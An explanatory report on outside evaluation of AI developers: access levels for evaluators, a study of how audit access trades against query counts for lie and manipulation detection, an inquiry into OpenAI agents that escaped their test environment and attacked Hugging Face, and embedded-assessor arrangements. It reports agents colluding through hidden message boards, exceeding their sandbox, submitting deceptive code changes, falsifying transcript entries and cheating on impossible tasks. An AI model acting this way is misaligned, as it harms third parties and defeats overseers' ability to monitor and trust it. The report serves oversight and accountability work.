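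*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sets out how much access different evaluation techniques need. Red teaming and tests on unfamiliar kinds of data need only black-box access. Searching for backdoors through gradients needs some access to the model's internals, and comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning needs nearly white-box access. The paper likens black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, although plenty of biology doesn't need one. A list of techniques also doesn't show how much an audit improves with deeper access, or whether an auditor could make up for shallow access by asking more questions.

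### Three access levels

An evaluator also needs information about the model and enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues combined model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, and the levels are an attempt to do so.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
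|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from the training data, brief statements about internal results, how the filters work and perform | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of the internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
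| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The matching is their own interpretation, based on the literature, discussions with experts and company disclosures up to January 2026, and they expect the levels to change as practice does. They thought developers could already provide AL2, but knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

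A developer that gives evaluators only the ordinary product, with its filters on and the model's reasoning hidden, does not meet even AL1, although it could truthfully call this black-box access.

The levels are less clear about time. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design their own and that AL2 evaluators have more, but they set the same minimum of 20 working days for both. Actual periods have often been much shorter. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted six days.

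A company that worries about its trade secrets may want to offer more of one aspect of access in place of another. Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, a backdoor is very hard to find through black-box access even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs.

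If a model gives a particular dangerous answer one time in 100, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can directly calculate how likely the model is to produce that exact wording.

### Trading access against queries and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure such trade-offs. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it was trained on, and how many parameters it had. They call the number of parameters "compute", so the term refers to the capacity of the auditor's tool, not the computation needed to run the audited model.

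For each combination of resources, they trained the probe and scored it on examples it had not seen. P(a, n, c) is the best score they found with access a, n queries and c parameters. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P, like a contour line on a map. If a curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, then more queries can make up for shallower access at that score. If a curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource makes no difference to the score.

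They applied the method to three tasks, with 64 runs of every combination.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from shallow to deep | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
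| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts from each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Each classifier had five inputs, and in the fairness task one of them marked which of two groups a person belonged to. The four language models are open-weight and have between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Hidden layers are the successive stages of calculation between a model's input and output. The researchers revealed them to the probe starting from the output end.

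#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap here is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a bank's model approves 70% of men and 55% of women, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. The researchers trained their classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one, so that the probe had a wide range of gaps to estimate.

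The number of queries mattered much more than the depth of access. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries, a large probe given only yes-or-no predictions was already quite accurate.

Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain everything the audit needs, so the main limit is the number of queries. An ordinary auditor who counts approvals faces the same limit. If the true approval rate is about half, comparing 50 people from each group gives a standard error of 0.10 for the difference in approval rates. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 5,000 people from each group, but the auditor still doesn't need to look inside the model.

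The benefit of a larger probe is harder to apply to real audits, because the question only required subtracting one average from another, which takes almost no computing power. The smaller probes may have been limited more by the format of the data than by the question. Some had layers only one or two neurons wide, and part of their input was the distances between pairs of queries, which came to 4,950 numbers for 100 queries.

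#### Manipulated answers

The manipulation task tested whether the probe could use a query and the reported response to detect when a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. For example, a regulator might ask how a bank's model would treat one applicant, and the bank might report the model's answer for another. The researchers chose replacement inputs that reversed the model's decision, left its confidence about the same and otherwise resembled the original input as closely as possible.

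The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Probes given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or parameters. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, then the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The average with every layer visible was therefore only about 0.69, though this includes probes with a single query per model, which scored close to chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but extra parameters rarely did.

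These results depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues picked the most similar replacement without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough for nearly perfect detection. An auditor can't know beforehand which kind of cheating to expect. The developer in the experiment also handed over genuine activations from the wrong input, but a real developer might fabricate them.

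An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers might still detect manipulation by asking about hundreds of nearly identical applicants and looking for decisions that change without reason. The probe that scored 0.50 judged one answer at a time, so its score doesn't rule this out.

#### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies by language models. Each model had said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. For example, when told to lie, Llama said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

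Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 for probes without access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 for probes with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

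Extra transcripts don't seem to quite make up for missing access. On average, the probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. But the largest probe's scores differ a great deal between the four models.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
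|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts without hidden layers did as well as 100 with one hidden layer. On Gemma, it took about thirty times as many transcripts to make up for the missing layer. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts were not enough, and on Qwen they fell far short. An auditor who applied Mistral's ratio to Qwen would have accepted far too few transcripts in place of the hidden layer.

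Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lies. In these, a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, deliberately picked a wrong option, or described itself as the opposite of what it normally claimed to be. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.

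More transcripts made this worse at every hidden layer, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Deeper access also reduced the score on the wrong-option lies. The probes had probably overfitted to one kind of lie. They may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, because it was in the model's context when the researchers recorded its activations. Deeper access helps an auditor little if their examples of lying don't resemble the lies the model would tell in use.

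#### What the experiment can't settle

All these scores are lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources. A better way of analysing the reply text, for example, could close some of the gap between auditors with and without access to hidden layers. The experiment can therefore show that a given level of access is enough for a task, but not that a lower level never would be.

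Drawing level curves requires every level of access and the right answers, so auditors normally can't do it for the model they are auditing and have to rely on curves from other models. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and the third covered a single kind of audit. Goyal and colleagues say their curves don't represent all possible audits.

In the experiment, the simulated auditors could at most view the hidden layers. They couldn't use gradients, fine-tune the models or inspect their weights or training data, so the small benefit of going beyond the first hidden layer is weak evidence about the tools that much of the 2024 argument relies on.

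The best evidence on those tools in this literature comes from an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, who cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team with only the programming interface did not. This fits the claim that people who can only ask a model questions miss some failures. But because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more, and a developer would need to know that to decide which to share.

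White-box access also seems to help less in some other tests. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison of deception detectors in which the white-box versions only weakly outperformed the black-box ones.

### Judging a refusal of deeper access

Whether limited access is evidence of obstruction depends on the question being asked and on what the developer offers instead. Suppose a law requires a lender to let outsiders measure its model's fairness gap. A lender that reveals no activations but allows 10,000 queries has given them what they need. Showing them every activation for only 50 queries sounds more open, but it leaves them with a standard error of about 0.14, nearly as large as the gap of 0.15 in the earlier example.

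Queries are a poor substitute for deeper access when the developer might be tampering with the answers. If it supplies only yes-or-no predictions, outsiders have to trust the answers they came to check. Queries are also a poor substitute when evaluators are looking for hidden objectives and backdoors. If a developer has pledged to allow that search but offers only a chat interface, allowing more queries won't do much to fulfil the pledge.

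For lie detection, a developer would find it hard to justify sharing no model internals by arguing that full access is too dangerous. On three of the four language models, the single hidden layer nearest the output gave nearly all of the benefit of internal access. Sharing that layer still carries some security risk, but it restricts access much less than sharing nothing, and a developer has to consider milder restrictions before it can call a refusal justified.

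Developers could also misuse the idea that queries can replace access, because almost any restriction looks reasonable if the developer can say that a larger query allowance makes up for it. Outsiders can't test that claim without the access they have been refused. The developer could test it by training the same detector with and without the hidden layers, and give evaluators both scores. Results from somebody else's model are weak support for the claim, since detection scores from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma.

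An evaluator who accepts restricted access should disclose the restrictions when reporting the results. Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditors' access and methods. "We found no hidden objective" means much less from a team that could only question the model than from one that had the weights and training data. A developer that quotes the finding without mentioning the access gives customers more reassurance than the evaluator did.

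## The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

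OpenAI said it would work with METR on a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident", The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, then spent six days in OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the terms of their access, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) do so in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set most of those terms and later relaxed some of them, so it is hard to say whether it was obstructing the inquiry or was merely unprepared for one.

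### What the investigators could ask

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions.

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

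METR had published its own list of questions for such inquiries the day before, and the first six questions resemble items on it. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It had an interest in doing so, because the question might put some of the blame on someone else's test, but the answer was informative. The creators of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the way the task requires, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

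Everything else was out of scope, so the investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the agents' messaging system, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the inquiry's scope. Nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

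These dates excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI described both in a public talk in early August.

The end date also made the answer to an in-scope question less certain. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them delete or edit messages on the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

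### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The message board showed what the agents wrote to each other, but the investigators needed the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, to learn who had written a message and why. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, and supplied most of the relevant transcripts only on the third visit.

| Visit | Transcripts supplied so far | Messages traced to an agent in those transcripts | Limit on AI use, tokens per minute |
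|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Not measured | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 3 of 15 about the attack | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 on all subjects | 400 million |

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts, but the full board did not arrive until late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

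On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records. To save time, they said they were also happy to go ahead with what they had if the report described the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer. It invited them to come back with questions about how the existing records had been put together.

During the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much that search had missed, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It told the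 investigators this on 12 August and offered a third visit with a fuller set of transcripts.

OpenAI compiled the new set with a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most of the missing activity came from transcripts that ended early or lost a section when an agent's working environment was reset.

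The extra transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. They also discovered only then that agents had falsified some of the actions recorded in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. If the inquiry had ended after the two days OpenAI originally planned, the public would probably have learned neither fact from it.

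### A model that nobody could question

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model called HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could read what HPIM had written in July but could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Transcripts record what the agents did under one set of conditions, but finding out why they did it usually requires changing those conditions. An investigator might give HPIM only solvable tasks, or tell it plainly that nobody would check how it got its answers, and see whether it still attacked other companies. Without access to the model, Wijk and colleagues had to rely largely on the explanations in the agents' reasoning. That evidence is useful, but it can't show whether removing one of the stated reasons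 would have prevented the attack.

The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which ran about 5% of the agents. They used it mainly to read the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents search them, classify the findings and write up the results, then checked samples by hand. OpenAI lifted the model's cybersecurity safety filters so that it could do this work.

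These AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third error concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous", according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

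Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They judged that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that nobody could have done the work without AI in the time available. The AI's output came to well over a thousand pages, and the three of them did not have time to read and use much of the results of several searches, including one for agents that had evaded security checks.

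### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It read several drafts between 1 and 24 August and commented on their structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before both reports were published on 26 August.

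The published report opens with a redaction statement, which says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so.

Marking the cuts is much better than making them silently, and most of the marked cuts look minor. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. Other cuts removed part of an agent's name, the exact length of the transcripts, and information about how OpenAI trained and used HPIM.

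The authors first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, then decided that this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI removed the method for estimating how long the resets lasted and the reasons for thinking 7.5% too high, citing intellectual property, so readers can't check whether the reduction was justified. A different method, tracing messages, gave a consistent result, so the omission matters less.

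The redaction statement also covers only the inquiry's conclusions about seven questions and an agreed period. OpenAI could therefore have withheld something important about the training of HPIM without making the statement false.

The investigators acknowledged another pressure on the text. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims. Readers can't tell which judgment calls they meant, or whether a team without this worry would have written a harsher report. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone to have this effect, because the investigators knew it would decide whom to invite next time.

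### The critics and the replies

Much of the political criticism came from Congress. The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He objected that the agreed period excluded the message boards of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests, and why it had supplied data from only a limited period. He also cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

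Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into the incident, said OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. His claim and the redaction statement could both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a detail can be important to a senator without affecting the answers to the seven questions.

The main defence of OpenAI is that it kept improving the investigators' access. It brought them back twice, raised the limit on their AI use tenfold and measured how incomplete the early transcripts were. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, found them forthcoming and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI's own investigation was still under way at the time, so the outsiders were asking for records from people who were still working out what had happened.

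METR took no payment either, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The investigators needed the models to read the transcripts, so the free use is hard to see as a fee. But it meant that OpenAI controlled both the evidence and much of the capacity to analyse it.

OpenAI's reply to senators was more general. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published "a detailed report". OpenAI's report covers the whole two months, but in less depth than the outsiders gave to their one week. Forlini noted that it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, and contained no code and none of the agents' actual messages. Outsiders therefore know about the excluded weeks mostly from OpenAI's account of its own failure.

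### What a root-cause inquiry would need

METR's post of 28 July, which The Decoder summarises, distinguishes what happened in an incident from what caused it. A root-cause inquiry would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR wants independent researchers to lead such inquiries or at least review them in depth.

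| What METR says investigators need | What they had in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | A little over 90% of activity on the main board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Training was out of scope |
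| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | Training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days in the offices, four weeks from agreement to publication |

The August inquiry came close to this standard on transcripts and interviews but fell far short on everything else. METR also accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues called their inquiry "brief" and its answers "preliminary", and did not claim to have found the root cause.

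OpenAI had promised an assessment of how its models behaved during the incident. By the third visit, competent outsiders had enough access to make one, so the access was effective for what the company had promised. It was not enough to find out why the models behaved that way, but OpenAI had not promised that. A developer that writes its own access duty can avoid obstruction by promising little.

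### Obstruction or haste

OpenAI seems to have left out the missing transcripts in haste. A security team that has just discovered a break-in naturally searches for signs of it, which explains the first selection. A company trying to hide the rest would be unlikely to calculate that its selection covered 30% of the activity and share that figure. But OpenAI turned down the 3 August request, saying a complete set would take too long, and less than two weeks later a simple search produced nearly everything relevant. OpenAI's answer may have been true, because the final set was narrower than the one the investigators had first proposed, but it could have offered the simple search at the start.

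The reliance on AI readers was also due to the shortage of time, and would have been a problem in any inquiry this short. Any test of obstruction should take into account how much a visit of a given length can cover.

OpenAI had a plausible justification for making HPIM unavailable, since the model had just helped to break into another company and OpenAI says it locked out its own staff too. But a milder restriction might also have worked. Once the immediate emergency was over, OpenAI could perhaps have let the investigators question the model in a sealed environment without any tools.

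Haste is a poor explanation for the narrow scope. When OpenAI extended the visits from two days to six, it did not extend the period under review or add questions about training, even though it was already talking publicly about what its agents had done in May and in the days after 13 July. A wider scope would have overloaded three people who already couldn't read all the results they had, but OpenAI could have admitted more people or agreed to a second inquiry. Even so, OpenAI had not promised to cover those events, so its offer was limited but did not breach any commitment.

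OpenAI's later use of the report is harder to defend, because the company offered it in reply to questions it had not covered. Casar had written on 10 August with questions about the incident and a request for logs. By his account, OpenAI's response of 31 August pointed him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. The report does not cover how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet in the previous months, because the investigators were not allowed to look into it. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI supplied some of the logs a week after the deadline, while Casar says that it failed to release them as requested. A congressman's letter does not by itself oblige a company to answer, so this was evasion, not obstruction.

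Several pieces of evidence could settle whether more than haste was involved, and OpenAI holds nearly all of them.

The most telling evidence would be a record of which transcripts OpenAI's own investigators were using on 30 July. If they were still working from the 80 they gave the outsiders, OpenAI was disorganised. If they already had 1,200, OpenAI gave outsiders a much worse version than it used itself, which Rule 34 forbids in US lawsuits.

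The correspondence about access would show what the investigators requested, what OpenAI refused and the reasons it gave at the time. Blumenthal asked for much of this by 24 September. According to Hawley, Altman also declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

It also matters when OpenAI learned of the agents' other channels. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who found the German website suggest that the company knew about it by June. If so, OpenAI knew of related misconduct when it set the dates of the inquiry, and its reasons for those dates would need a closer look, though this would not prove that it chose them to exclude the website.

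OpenAI's later conduct may be the easiest evidence for outsiders to get. If its staff resume work with HPIM while outsiders still have no access, the security reason for the restriction will look like a pretext. If OpenAI excluded some weeks only because it was short of time, it can let outsiders examine them once the emergency has passed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. This was far longer than the August visits, but it did not cover the excluded weeks.

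## Embedded assessors and control over what they publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer's systems or offices for a set period. Embedded assessors can end up in the same position as the developer's employees, who see far more than any outside evaluator but can publish almost none of it without permission. Evaluators who test only the public product learn no secrets and can usually publish what they find, but most of what an assessor learns from training records and internal code is confidential, so the developer has a say in what reaches the public.

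In its answers to a 2025 survey, OpenAI said that evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish without approval, but that results from testing before release needed its approval (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). It also said it had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

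### Permission to publish

In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and it questioned OpenAI's researchers. But OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned the tests themselves, and could be carried out in 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

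METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's response to a request for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. METR's draft account mentioned differences on this subject between the earlier draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats the contents of drafts as confidential.

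METR disclosed the cut in a footnote and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers know what the missing passage was about, but not what had changed between the two versions. Companies have an ordinary reason to protect drafts, since people write less freely if outsiders may quote their drafts. But the missing passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed.

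OpenAI later published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under one contract, a tester could publish non-commercial research only if the text disclosed no confidential information and OpenAI had approved it in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of any model version not publicly available on the proposed publication date. A tester who found a problem in an early version therefore couldn't simply wait for the launch to publish, because OpenAI might release a different version. The contract's terms were also confidential.

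OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had all published reports after such a review. But the excerpts set no limit on the reasons OpenAI could give for refusing approval, so testers had to rely on the company to use this power only for the purposes it described.

### A public report without a company veto

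METR obtained better terms for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

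METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then chose which non-public facts METR could reveal. METR wrote the public report on its own. The companies had no right to approve it, and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. A company with a veto might well have asked for softer wording.

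METR could show readers only evidence the companies had cleared. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

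The companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their information. A company with embarrassing evidence would have had the most reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR may have needed to offer this option to get four competitors to take part, but it means the four are not necessarily typical of the industry.

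That summer, METR agreed to tighter restrictions in return for deeper access when it and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to CNA, from 21 July to 11 August their two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises.

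The two researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack overlapped with this pilot, and the inquiry's authors were allowed to mark redactions, so OpenAI was already able to offer that term. The pilot tested security systems, and publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it could help an attacker. That is a good reason to remove details or delay a report, but not to stop evaluators from saying that they removed something.

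### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026). The team would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (whether they behave as people intend) during and after training. Amodei wrote that such evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

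Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

The promises about publication matter as much as the promise of access, because an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access and duty of secrecy could tell the public nothing. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, a bank supervisor works for a public authority and does not need the bank's invitation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

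#### Faculty at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", including the freedom to speak directly to staff and follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys its models.

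Anthropic added that many details were still undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture plans to work with other AI developers.

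On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures. The signatories also ask for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation, according to Reuters.

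Accenture's main difficulty is meeting the condition on commercial business. It helps companies and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluations, which the letter allows as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

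METR was negotiating to take part at Anthropic using its own funding. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

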